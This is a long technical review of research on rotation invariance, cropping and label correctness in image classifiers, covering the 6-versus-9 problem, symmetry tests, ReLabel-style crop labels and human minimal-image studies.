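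Requiring invariance to an extrinsic symmetry can hurt a classifier, even though it only forces the network to treat inputs it will never meet, such as an upside-down 4, like ones it will. The 2022 paper conjectured that this might help learning, but Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with four points in space, two of each label. The two labels lie at different heights, so a flat plane between them separates the labels perfectly. A linear rule that is invariant to reflection in that plane cannot use height. Seen from above, the points form a square in which opposite corners share a label, and no straight line gets more than three of the four right. The invariance therefore makes an easy problem unsolvable for this kind of rule, although the reflected points never occur in the data.

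### A ten percent floor for printed digits

When a symmetry is incorrect, a network that has it must make a certain number of errors however well it learns. An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit. Its best choice is the label that is most common there, and every picture in the orbit with another label is an error. Adding these up gives

smallest possible error = sum over all orbits of (probability of the orbit − probability of its most common label)

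Wang and colleagues prove this bound in general and apply it to printed digits, with each of the ten digits making up a tenth of the data. If every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, then each orbit that contains a 6 also contains a 9. A classifier whose output doesn't change under half-turns must give both the same label, so it gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong. These digits make up a fifth of the data, so the error is at least 10 percent and the accuracy at most 90 percent. If 6s made up 12 percent of the data and 9s only 8 percent, the minimum error would be 8 percent, reached by labeling both digits as 6.

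They then trained an ordinary convolutional network and one that is invariant to all four quarter-turns and their mirror images. The accuracies, in percent, for the digits that matter most were:

| Digits | Network | All ten | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | ordinary | 96.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Printed | invariant | 92.5 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 63.1 | 98.4 | 76.2 |
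| MNIST | ordinary | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | invariant | 96.2 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

On printed digits, the invariant network exceeded the theoretical maximum accuracy of 90 percent. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that a rotated 9 is identical to a 6, which is only approximately true. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two differ slightly in some fonts. The network classified about 70 percent of the 6s and 9s correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between them.

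Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, and the invariant network classified about 94.5 percent of them correctly. On MNIST, its accuracy fell most on the 2s. Wang and colleagues attribute this to mirror images, since a 2 flipped top to bottom looks like a handwritten 5, and a 4 turned by 90 degrees and then flipped looks like a 7. Accuracy on printed 2s and 5s barely fell, presumably because a printed 5 has sharp corners that a flipped 2 lacks. Each run used only 1,000 test pictures, or about 100 per digit, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

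*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) lists 2 and 5, along with 6 and 9, as pairs that rotation makes ambiguous. This is doubtful for 2 and 5, because a 2 on a pocket calculator's display is still a 2 after a 180-degree turn and becomes a 5 only when mirrored. The paper's experiment uses upright digits for training and digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees for testing, so it doesn't include the 180-degree turn that would make a 6 into a 9.

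### Is an upside-down 6 still a 6?

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, disagree with the usual reading of the example and treat 6 and 9 as "distinct digits that simply look similar". On their view, rotating a 6 does not change its label but produces an image of a 6 that is very unlikely to occur, so the labels are symmetric under rotation even though the data distribution is not. In support, they cite the high accuracy of invariant networks in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

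Their own MNIST results support them too. They trained a small convolutional network on digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees and tested it on digits rotated the same way. If an upside-down 6 looked exactly like a 9, no classifier could tell them apart in this test, and the error would be at least 10 percent. The network's error over all ten digits was 2.4 percent, so most handwritten 6s carry some sign of which way up they are, perhaps in the curve of the stem.

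Printed digits, by contrast, suggest that a rotation can change the right label. In a font that uses the same shape for 6 and 9, a 6 turned upside down is the same picture as an upright 9. If rotation never changed the label, this picture would have two right answers, depending on how it was made. No classifier could always choose the correct one, because it receives only the picture.

Even for handwriting, the evidence shows only that a network can learn to tell a turned 6 from a 9 if its training includes turned digits with their source labels. A person who finds a turned 6 on a slip of paper will read it as a 9 because nothing suggests it was rotated. The best answer depends on how often pictures arrive upside down. If they never do, 9 is right, but if half of them do, the reader has to examine the stem to decide. Lawrence and colleagues label a turned digit by its source, while their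 opponents label it by what a viewer would read, and this difference explains most of their disagreement about handwritten digits.

In an ordinary rotation test with random quarter-turns, the choice of label for an upside-down 6 or 9 affects only 5 percent of the pictures, because a quarter of the digits end up upside down and a fifth of those are 6s or 9s. Lawrence and colleagues found that the accuracy of a network trained only on upright digits fell from 98.8 to 40.7 percent when they turned the test digits. Counting every disputed picture as correct would raise that to at most 46 percent.

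Another approach is to decide picture by picture. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an MNIST collection with added copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The collection keeps a copy only if a classifier trained on upright digits assigns it to some digit with a confidence of at least 0.9999. This adds 22,483 copies to the 60,000 originals, or about one turned copy in eight. The paper gives 0, 1, 8 and the pair 6 and 9 as examples of digits whose turned copies can pass. The method takes little work, but it relies on a classifier instead of a viewer, and classifiers can be very confident about pictures unlike any in their training. That may not matter much for building a training set, but an invariance test would be circular, because a classifier would decide the right answers used to test classifiers.

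### Telling turned pictures from originals

Lawrence and colleagues also offer a way to measure how lopsided a collection is. It needs no labels:

1. Split the pictures at random into two equal halves.
2. Turn each picture in one half by a random angle from the allowed set, and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell the two halves apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out pictures prepared in the same way.

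If every orientation is equally common among the originals, rotated pictures can't be distinguished from them, and accuracy stays near 50 percent. If all the originals are upright and the rotations are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with equal probability, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 percent. Among eight pictures, four are originals and, on average, the other four include one at each rotation. The one turned by 0 degrees looks like an original, so the best rule calls every upright picture an original and gets seven of the eight right.

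More generally, if a picture has r different orientations and m of them are equally common in the data while the rest never occur, the best possible accuracy is

1 − m / (2r)

With r = 4, this gives 87.5 percent for m = 1, 75 percent for m = 2 and 50 percent for m = 4.

On MNIST the measured accuracy was 86.9 percent, close to the ceiling. If an upside-down 6 were indistinguishable from a 9, the network could not recognise 6s and 9s rotated by 180 degrees as turned, and the ceiling would drop to 75 percent for those two digits and 85 percent for the whole dataset. The network exceeded 85 percent, so it must have distinguished most turned 6s from real 9s.

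Those differences need not be in the handwriting. In a similar test, *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a network was trained to tell mirrored photographs from originals, using 700,000 photographs of people from Instagram. It was 92 percent accurate. Maps of the regions that most influenced its answers often highlighted the corners of the picture, where JPEG compression leaves asymmetric traces. Training and testing on random crops, which hide the most obvious of these traces, lowered accuracy to 80 percent, and leaving out photographs with text lowered it to 74. The remaining cues included shirt collars, which button on a particular side, and the way people hold guitars. The same three networks scored only 55 to 59 percent on a different collection of photographs.

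The scores of the two tests are not comparable. Lin and colleagues mirrored every picture in one class, so a perfect network could score 100 percent. Lawrence and colleagues' procedure would leave a random half of that class unmirrored, so the maximum score would be 75 percent.

A low score also doesn't prove that a collection is symmetric, because the network may have failed to find the pattern. Lawrence and colleagues built an artificial case in which detecting the asymmetry required solving a hard classification problem first, and their small network stayed at 50 percent.

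### Galaxies, digits and arrows

A high score, for its part, says nothing about whether turning a picture changes its label. The test compares pictures with pictures and never looks at the labels. Photographs of cars are nearly all upright, so the score would be high, and an upside-down car is still a car. Arrows on road signs are the opposite case. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of arrows pointing up, right, down and left, and the task is to name the direction. Every orientation is equally common, so the symmetry test finds nothing, yet every quarter-turn changes the right answer. Using the formulas above, the results for four quarter-turns in idealised collections would be:

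| Pictures | Orientations that occur | Does turning change the label? | Best score on the symmetry test | Smallest error of a classifier blind to quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | all four | no | 50% | 0% |
| Upright cars | one | no | 87.5% | 0% |
| Printed 6s and 9s only | two | yes, by a half-turn | 75% | 50% |
| Arrows | all four | yes | 50% | 75% |

Rotating a picture of a galaxy preserves its label because space has no up or down. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) describes the network that won a competition with 326 participants to predict how volunteers would classify galaxies. The volunteers belonged to Galaxy Zoo, an online project that asks the public questions such as how rounded a galaxy is and how many spiral arms it has. Dieleman rotated the training pictures by random angles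 from 0 to 360 degrees, a range that would be wrong for digits. The shifts were at most 4 pixels in a picture 424 pixels wide, to keep the galaxy in the middle, since a large shift could have pushed it out of view.

Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the question. Mirroring a spiral galaxy doesn't change how many arms it has, but it does reverse the direction in which they wind. The original Galaxy Zoo collected votes on that direction. According to Dieleman and colleagues, Land and colleagues checked the votes in 2008 using mirrored pictures and found that volunteers favoured anticlockwise spirals by 2.5 percent in both the original and mirrored versions. A real excess of anticlockwise spirals would have become a clockwise excess in the mirrored pictures, so the preference must have come from the volunteers. Labels based on their votes therefore carry that bias.

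Astronomers still rely on this symmetry. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes a classifier for images from the Roman space telescope that averages a network's description of each picture over four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Its designers used only these four to keep the method simple and to avoid the interpolation artefacts that other angles would cause.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated robot arm that is similar to tasks like reading arrows. The robot had to either stack a triangle on a cube or sort objects by pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Its network was built so that mirroring the camera picture would mirror the movement. That is right for stacking but wrong for sorting, since the red cube belongs on the left in the mirrored scene as well. If a share c of the jobs is stacking, the network can succeed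 at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time, which is half the time when every job is sorting. The measured success rates followed this limit closely.

In a variation, they painted the two sides of the workspace different shades of grey, so that a mirrored scene never matched a real one and the symmetry became extrinsic. In principle, the network could learn which shade marked the left side, but it succeeded only 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary network.

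### Learning how far each class may turn

If starfish may turn freely and dogs may not, a single rotation range for all classes will be wrong for some of them. Augerino, a method from 2020, learns one range from the data. It turns each training picture by a random angle between −θ and θ and adjusts θ along with the network's weights. A wider range never makes the training pictures easier, so left to itself θ would shrink towards zero. Augerino therefore subtracts a reward for width from the training loss:

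loss = classification loss − λθ²

The range grows until the extra errors outweigh the reward, and the constant λ sets the balance.

Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, gave each class its own rotation range θ. Because the class is unknown at test time, their program first classifies the picture as it is, then rotates several copies within the predicted class's range and averages the results. They tested this on MNIST with the 6s and 9s rotated by at most 45 degrees and all other digits by any angle. Augerino learned a range of about 119 degrees for every digit, which is too wide for a 6. The class-specific version learned ranges near 45 degrees for the 6s and 9s and wider ones for the other digits. It correctly classified 97.49 percent of similarly rotated test digits, compared with 96.90 percent for Augerino.

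They also rotated a single 6 through 32 angles. The class-specific network classified it as a 6 up to roughly 90 degrees and as a 9 beyond that, as a viewer would. Augerino often still classified it as a 6 beyond 90 degrees, so it would score higher here if the original image's label counted as correct at every angle.

The class-specific version lost this advantage on other data. With narrower ranges for all digits, up to 60 degrees, it scored 98.18 percent and Augerino 98.55. On ten classes of unmodified photographs from CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), it scored 72.5 percent and Augerino 77.6, though the class-specific version did better on crabs at every angle. Mahan and colleagues think larger networks and longer training would close the gap, but they did not test this.

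The five classes chosen because they look much the same at any angle, such as crabs and sunflowers, mostly got wide ranges, and houses and skyscrapers got narrow ones. Clocks were an exception because many of the photographs show clock towers. Pictures of the sea got a wider range than expected, perhaps because sea and sky can look alike upside down. But a learned range shows how far a class can turn before the classifier's accuracy suffers, which isn't always how far it can turn before the correct label changes. In the experiment with narrow ranges, the 0s never turned in training, yet the program learned a wide range for them because turning a 0 does no harm. It also learned an oddly small range for the 7s, which Mahan and colleagues could not explain.

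Lawrence and colleagues similarly use their symmetry test to choose which rotations to apply to training pictures. The test's network estimates how likely each turned version is to be an original, and they allow only turns that score at least 0.45. They tried this with 1,000 training digits in three collections, one with upright digits, one with all digits turned and one with only the 3s, 4s and 5s turned. In each, the method came close to the better of two simple policies, turning everything and turning nothing.

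Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, build the range into the network. An ordinary rotation-equivariant network applies each filter at many angles around the full circle, while theirs learns which angles to use in each layer. For faces, the first layers may need all the angles because edges run in every direction, but later layers need fewer because faces are rarely upside down. If a layer keeps only angles between −90 and 90 degrees, turning the picture by 180 degrees replaces its output entirely, so later layers can tell a 6 from a 9. They report that such networks match fully equivariant ones on randomly rotated MNIST and beat them on telling 6s from 9s and on natural images.

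They also point out that partial equivariance is generally only approximate, and the sliding-window proof suggests why. If a classifier had to keep its answer under every turn of up to 45 degrees from any starting position, it would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because four 45-degree turns take one to the other. A permitted range therefore makes sense only if it is measured from the usual orientation, and a test picture may already be rotated away from that. If the photographer tilted the camera by 20 degrees, a test rotation of 30 degrees leaves the object either 50 or 10 degrees from upright, depending on the direction.

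## Crops checked against the position of the object

Deciding whether a rotation changes the right answer usually takes a human viewer, but a program can check a crop. ImageNet's annotators drew boxes around the labelled objects, so the program can compare the edges of the crop and the box to tell whether the object is still in the frame.

### Five million random crops

The standard training step, the random resized crop, cuts out between 8 and 100 percent of a photograph's area, and the network learns to give the crop the label of the whole photograph. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 validation images and compared them with the objects' bounding boxes. Eight percent of the crops did not overlap the object's box at all, and only 23.5 percent had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 with it.

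IoU compares two rectangles:

IoU = overlap / (crop area + box area − overlap)

Suppose the object's box measures 200 by 200 pixels, an area of 40,000, and the crop measures 300 by 200, an area of 60,000. If the crop covers three quarters of the box, the overlap is 30,000 pixels and the union is 70,000, so the IoU is 0.43. A crop that shows three quarters of the object can therefore fall below an IoU of 0.5.

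Tight crops inside a large object have a lower IoU. If an otter's box measures 320 by 320 pixels and a 160 by 160 crop lies wholly inside it, the overlap is the whole crop (25,600 pixels) and the union is the whole box (102,400). The IoU is 0.25, though the crop may show the otter's entire face. IoU is also low when the object is much smaller than the crop. An uncropped photograph of a bird whose box takes up a tenth of the picture has an IoU of 0.1, though the whole bird is in view.

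Size alone therefore limits the score. If the box takes up a share a of the picture, the IoU can exceed 0.5 only when the crop's share lies between a/2 and 2a. Training draws the crop's share evenly between 0.08 and 1, which gives an upper limit on how many crops can pass, even if every crop were ideally placed:

| Share of the picture inside the box | Crops that can exceed an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|
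| 100% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 10% | 13% |

In the first row, the object's box fills the photograph, so every crop overlaps it, yet nearly half fall below 0.5. The 23.5 percent is therefore not the share of usable crops, and most of the other 76.5 percent still show at least part of the object.

The 8 percent figure is firmer, and it probably understates the problem. Few objects are rectangular, so a crop that includes only a corner of the bounding box may contain only background. The box also doesn't show whether a person could recognise the object from the visible part. Testing that requires experiments with viewers, such as those on minimal images (the smallest crops in which people can still name the object).

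Yun and colleagues train for 300 passes over the data. If 8 percent of crops leave out the object, an average photograph would be cropped without its object 24 times during training. Most of these crops must come from photographs with small or off-centre objects.

### Giving each crop its own label

A crop that misses the labelled object may show a different one. One of Yun and colleagues' examples is a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. If the crop lands on the barn, the network is trained to classify a barn as an ox. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3 percent of the pictures.

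Yun and colleagues' repair, ReLabel, gives every crop a label computed for its own part of the picture:

1. They run each training photograph once through EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier trained on extra data.
2. They remove the final averaging step, so the classifier scores the labels separately at each position of a 15 by 15 grid.
3. They store this label map, keeping only the five leading classes, which takes 10 gigabytes instead of about 1,000.
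4. Whenever training draws a crop, the program averages the part of the map under the crop and turns the result into probabilities. The network learns to match those.

Making the maps takes about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 328 for training a ResNet-50, and looking up the labels adds 0.5 percent to the training time. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5 to 78.9 percent. To find out where the gain came from, Yun and colleagues also trained on partial versions of the repair:

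| Labels used in training | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.5% |
| One machine label for the whole picture | 77.5% |
| One machine label for each crop | 78.4% |
| Several machine labels for the whole picture | 78.5% |
| Several machine labels for each crop | 78.9% |

Matching the label to the crop raises accuracy by 0.9 points on its own. The result depends on a good labeller, since maps from a much weaker classifier, EfficientNet-B1, lowered accuracy to 76.1 percent.

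The repaired labels are also less certain for crops that miss the box, where the leading label's average probability is below 0.6. That is still fairly high for a crop with no labelled object in it. Some of these crops show another ImageNet object, as with the barn. The method may also contribute, because the labeller processes the whole photograph and its scores at one position depend on pixels well outside it, so a patch of grass beside an ox can pick up some of the ox's score.

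*MEAL V2* (Shen and Savvides, 2020) avoids this by running a group of teacher networks on each crop and training the student to match their averaged output. Its example is a photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, in which a person takes up more of the picture than the fish. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.15 to 80.67 percent, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the handling of crops, because learning from a teacher also helps in other ways, such as with similar dog breeds. Running a teacher on every crop is also slow. Yun and colleagues put the added time with one large teacher at more than four times the normal training time.

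*Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) lowers the label's confidence as a picture is shifted further, which requires neither bounding boxes nor a teacher model. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shifts the 32-pixel pictures by up to 4 pixels. The paper reports that shifts of up to 16 pixels, which can push three quarters of the picture out of the frame, raised the error by 2.19 percent when the labels stayed fully confident. The method accounts for how much of the picture is gone but doesn't check whether the object was in that part.

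### Why the wrong labels do little damage

Random resized cropping stays in use because it helps accuracy far more than the wrong labels hurt it. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, took the step apart by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different kinds of cropping:

| Training crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the same central crop | 63.5% |
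| Central crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.9% |
| Random shift of up to 30%, then a central crop | 69.1% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Shifting alone accounts for 5.6 of the 6.6 points, which is surprising because a convolutional network's design is meant to handle shifts.

When Bouchacourt and colleagues changed the distribution of crop sizes so that the average crop covered only about a sixth of the picture, accuracy fell to 63.7 percent, almost the same as with no random cropping. They attribute the drop to the difference in apparent object size between training and testing. Smaller crops would also be mislabelled more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

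The training loss helps explain why a moderate share of wrong labels does so little harm. Yun and colleagues show that if the same picture appears equally often under two labels, the loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half. Likewise, if crops of bare water come from photographs labelled "tench", "canoe" and many other labels, the network learns to spread its prediction over all of them. This need not change its prediction for a crop that shows the fish. The harm is greater when a background nearly always comes with one label, because the network then learns to predict that label from the background.

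How much the variety helps depends on the amount of data. In *DeiT III*, a study of how to train vision transformers, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) tried a gentler method called simple random crop. It scales the photograph so that its shorter side matches the training size, adds 4 mirrored pixels on every side and cuts out a full-size square at a random position. For a 4:3 photograph, the square covers about three quarters of the area, compared with an average of 54 percent for the random resized crop. Their main reason for the change is that a random resized crop may not contain the labelled object, as happens in some of their example crops from photographs of a zebra and a train.

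The gentler crop was worse on ImageNet's usual 1.28 million training pictures, where a small transformer lost 0.9 points, but better on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger. A network trained on that many pictures is less likely to memorise them and gains less from extra variety, so the mismatched labels and object sizes matter more.

### The classes that lose

Random resized cropping can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy for 12.3 percent of ImageNet classes, by as much as 22 points. Each class has 50 validation pictures, so one picture changes accuracy by 2 points and some of the small losses will be due to chance. But a 22-point loss is 11 pictures, and some classes lost accuracy consistently over repeated training runs.

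Bouchacourt and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the affected classes, but overlapping labels may explain two of the worst, "cassette player" and "maillot" (a kind of swimsuit). ImageNet also has a "tape player" class and a second maillot class. If a network predicts the second label more often in place of the first, its accuracy on the first falls, even though it recognises the object as well as before.

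Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun drew wider attention to the problem in 2022 by reporting accuracy losses of up to 20 percent on some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) followed this up using validation labels that list every correct class for a picture. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, appeared in the same photographs as other classes, or differed from them only in fine detail. Many of the reported losses therefore came partly from scoring each picture against a single label. Adjusting the cropping for particular classes improved accuracy on the affected ones by about 2.5 percent. Bouchacourt and colleagues had also tried separate training distortions for each class and found no significant gain, but they measured accuracy over all classes, which an improvement in a few classes barely changes.

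The effect also appears outside ImageNet. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) trained ResNet-50s on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the crops got stronger, average accuracy rose and then fell, and each class had its best accuracy at a different strength. The fall was steeper than Balestriero and colleagues had found on ImageNet, possibly because cropping away the same share of a tiny picture leaves far fewer pixels.

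### Safe margins for digits

Cropping out part of a digit can turn it into a different digit. On MNIST, a program can rule this out without bounding boxes, because the background is black and the digit's edges are easy to find. A full-size digit leaves 8 of the 28 rows empty, but the margins above and below it can differ because MNIST centres digits by their centre of mass.

Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, show a digit that could move 8 pixels left, 4 right, 5 up or 3 down without losing any of its strokes. Earlier researchers had limited random shifts to 2 pixels in each direction. Byerly and colleagues accept that limit as safe for all digits, but they instead measure each digit's margins and choose a random shift within them. They warn that a 7 shifted too far left could lose part of its top bar and pass for a 1, and that an 8 or 9 shifted too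 far down could pass for a 0 because only its upper loop stays in view. The example digit would only just stay whole under the 3-pixel shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' grid.

Photographed digits have no black border of known width. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, with a standard list of random distortions. For SVHN, they removed sideways shifts from the list because an 8 pushed half out of the picture can look like a 3, and rotations because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. They kept both for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

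They also kept vertical shifts for the house numbers, although by Byerly and colleagues' reasoning an 8 shifted down could become a 0. Dropping all sideways shifts also excludes shifts of a pixel or two, which would rarely cut off half a digit.

### The central crop at test time

Most photographs aren't square, and the standard central crop removes more from them than the thin margin it removes from a square one. A 4:3 photograph resized to a height of 256 pixels is 341 pixels wide, so the 224-pixel crop discards 17 percent of the width on each side and keeps 57 percent of the area.

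The central crop keeps most objects in the picture. According to *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025), the labelled objects in the validation pictures are mostly near the centre, seldom in a corner, and fill about half of the picture on average. *Enhanced Performance of Pre-Trained Networks by Matched Augmentation Distributions* (2022) shows exceptions where the crop removes part of a mushroom, part of a kangaroo or, in more severe cases, the whole object. The crop also cuts long objects that lie along the picture's longer side.

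None of these studies reports how often this happens, but accuracy is some indication. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) compared the usual test crop with one that spans the full shorter side of the photograph. Across four networks, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.3 points. But the wider crop restores only the thin margin. It still omits the left and right ends of a landscape photograph, and it makes objects appear slightly smaller.

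Tighter crops are more likely to miss the object. *A²* (2026) tested a classifier that used only the central 128 by 128 pixels of each picture in Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. On the 58 test pictures with the bird furthest from the centre, where the crop can miss the bird completely, a method that finds the bird first was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than this classifier. On the 58 most centred pictures, it was 1.7 points less accurate. These differences amount to only four pictures and one picture.

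Because off-centre objects are rare, ordinary tests also reveal little about how well networks classify them. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) used bounding boxes to build a safer shift test for a dataset with many objects per picture. The test shifts each picture cyclically until the edge of an object's box touches the edge of the frame, so the object stays whole. For ImageNet, the paper used a hundred pictures with objects at the boundary. Networks trained on mostly centred objects did very badly on these tests.

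### Zooming to the right place

If the crop matters, a better crop should correct some errors. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, resized every validation picture to 36 different scales and cut a 224-pixel window around each of nine points. They counted a picture as correct if the network got at least one of the 324 versions right. They also repeated the count with only the 36 most useful versions:

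| Network | Standard central crop | Any of 36 versions | Any of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

Taesiri and colleagues conclude that the networks could recognise nearly all of these objects if they received the right region. The numbers are upper limits, because the count uses the correct label to pick the successful version. Random guessing is also too weak a comparison. A network that can't distinguish two breeds of poodle will output each of them under some framings, so it gets the right answer without having recognised the breed. Such luck must account for some of the 21 points that ResNet-50 gains.

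A fairer test combines the predictions for several zoomed versions of an image without using the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues found that this improves accuracy on ImageNet photographs but lowers it on sketches and artistic renditions. The improvement on photographs is much smaller than the table suggests.

Part of the benefit comes from the object's size rather than its position. Touvron and colleagues found in 2019 that enlarging the test crop from 224 to 288 pixels raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0 to 78.4 percent, because objects then appeared closer to their size in training. At 448 pixels, accuracy fell to 76.6 percent.

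The same difficulty affects work on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ten volunteers cropped these pictures to the object by hand, and the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong network, rose from 44.73 to 59.63 percent. The study used smaller inputs for the cropped pictures to even out the object sizes, but the paper notes that enlargement may still explain some of the gain. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the collection from almost zero to 14.58 percent just by enlarging the centre. That figure is hard to interpret because the pictures were chosen for ResNet-50's mistakes, so almost any change to them will produce some right answers.

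Cropping to the object isn't a good general rule either. Volkov and colleagues cut out each of the 96,051 boxes they had drawn, about two per picture, and classified the cutouts. The accuracies, judged by their new labels, were:

| Network | Whole picture | Largest object only | At least one object right | Every object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 89.0% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 71.4% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 55.4% |
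| EVA-02 (supervised transformer) | 91.4% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 58.0% |

Classifiers can fail to recognise an object that a crop keeps in view. Even when the crop is filled by the largest object, they are less accurate than on the whole picture. In about one picture in ten, the networks get the largest object wrong and a smaller one right, so Volkov and colleagues question the standard test crop. They attribute the heavy losses in the last column to training on full pictures, which does not prepare supervised networks for small objects in tight crops.

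### Right answers without the object

Classifiers can also name an object that has been removed from the picture. Fatima and colleagues erased the labelled objects from the ImageNet validation pictures, filled the holes with plausible background and ran a ConvNeXt on the results. The model still often named the missing object for some classes, including snorkel, volleyball, canoe and geyser. Objects in these classes tend to be smaller and less centred, though the correlation is weak.

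They then pasted the objects back at different sizes, in the centre or in the top right corner, on either their own background or one from another picture. A ResNet-50 with 76.1 percent accuracy on the ordinary pictures scored:

| Size of the object in a 224-pixel picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
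| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by at most 6 points, while changing the background lowers it by 18 to 30. The larger drop occurs partly because the image loses a background associated with the right label and partly because it gains one associated with a wrong label.

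A crop test that scores against the source label can reward a classifier for naming an object that the crop removed. If the crop cuts out the ball and leaves the players and the net, the answer "volleyball" still counts as both correct and consistent. Volkov and colleagues found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8 percent of the validation pictures, about 1,900, so the source labels of those pictures are wrong even before cropping.

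## How people recognise the same shifted, cropped and rotated pictures

Researchers can use a bounding box to check that part of an object is still in the frame, but they need human viewers to check that this part is enough to recognise the object. They have therefore shown people tight crops, rotated objects and neighbouring video frames. Most small changes barely affect people's answers, but recognition can drop sharply when little of the object is left.

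### The smallest crop that people can name

In 2016, Ullman, Assif and colleagues, in *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, looked for the point at which cropping makes an object unrecognisable. They took ten grey-scale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and searched downwards from the whole object:

1. Show a patch of the picture to a group of viewers.
2. If at least half of them recognise the object, make five slightly reduced versions of the patch, by cropping it or lowering its resolution.
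3. Show each reduced version to new viewers, and continue with those that at least half recognise.
4. If a patch passes but all five of its reduced versions fail, record it as a minimal image.

About 14,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 3,553 patches, with about 40 viewers per patch. They could look for as long as they liked, and the program enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels. Each worker took part only once and saw only one patch from each picture, so nobody could recognise a small patch from having seen a larger one.

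The share of viewers who recognised a minimal image was on average 57 percentage points higher than the share who recognised its least recognisable reduced version. A patch that 80 percent of people can name would typically have a slightly smaller version that only 23 percent can name. A similar cut to the whole picture has little effect, because people can still identify the object from the rest of it.

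If a crop is tight enough, moving it very slightly can change the right answer. Measuring box overlap would not detect this, because the overlap hardly changes when the crop loses one more strip of the image.

Ullman and colleagues also gave the same crops to computer models, including a deep convolutional network. Recognition dropped by 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. The researchers concluded that people rely on features and processes that the models lack.

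### Crops that change a network's answer

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks also have sudden drops in recognition, but at different places in the picture than people do. They call a region a "fragile recognition image" if slightly changing its position or size switches a network's answer between right and wrong.

A network can classify far more crops than people can, so the researchers tested every square region of a given size. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a square with a fifth of the shorter side is 75 pixels wide and has about 127,500 possible positions. They enlarged each region to the network's input size and counted the answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. They then compared each region with those made by moving it one pixel or by shrinking its side by two pixels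 within its old boundaries. A region is fragile in the "loose" sense if at least one such change flips the result, and in the "strict" sense if every one does.

The search covered 500 ImageNet validation pictures and three networks, and took about five minutes per picture on eight graphics processors. ResNet was the most fragile. Almost 2 percent of regions were loosely fragile to shrinking when their sides were 80 percent as long as the picture's shorter side. At 20 percent, almost 8 percent were, or roughly 10,000 regions in the example photograph. About 0.4 percent of these smaller regions were strictly fragile, and such regions are the closest equivalent of human minimal images.

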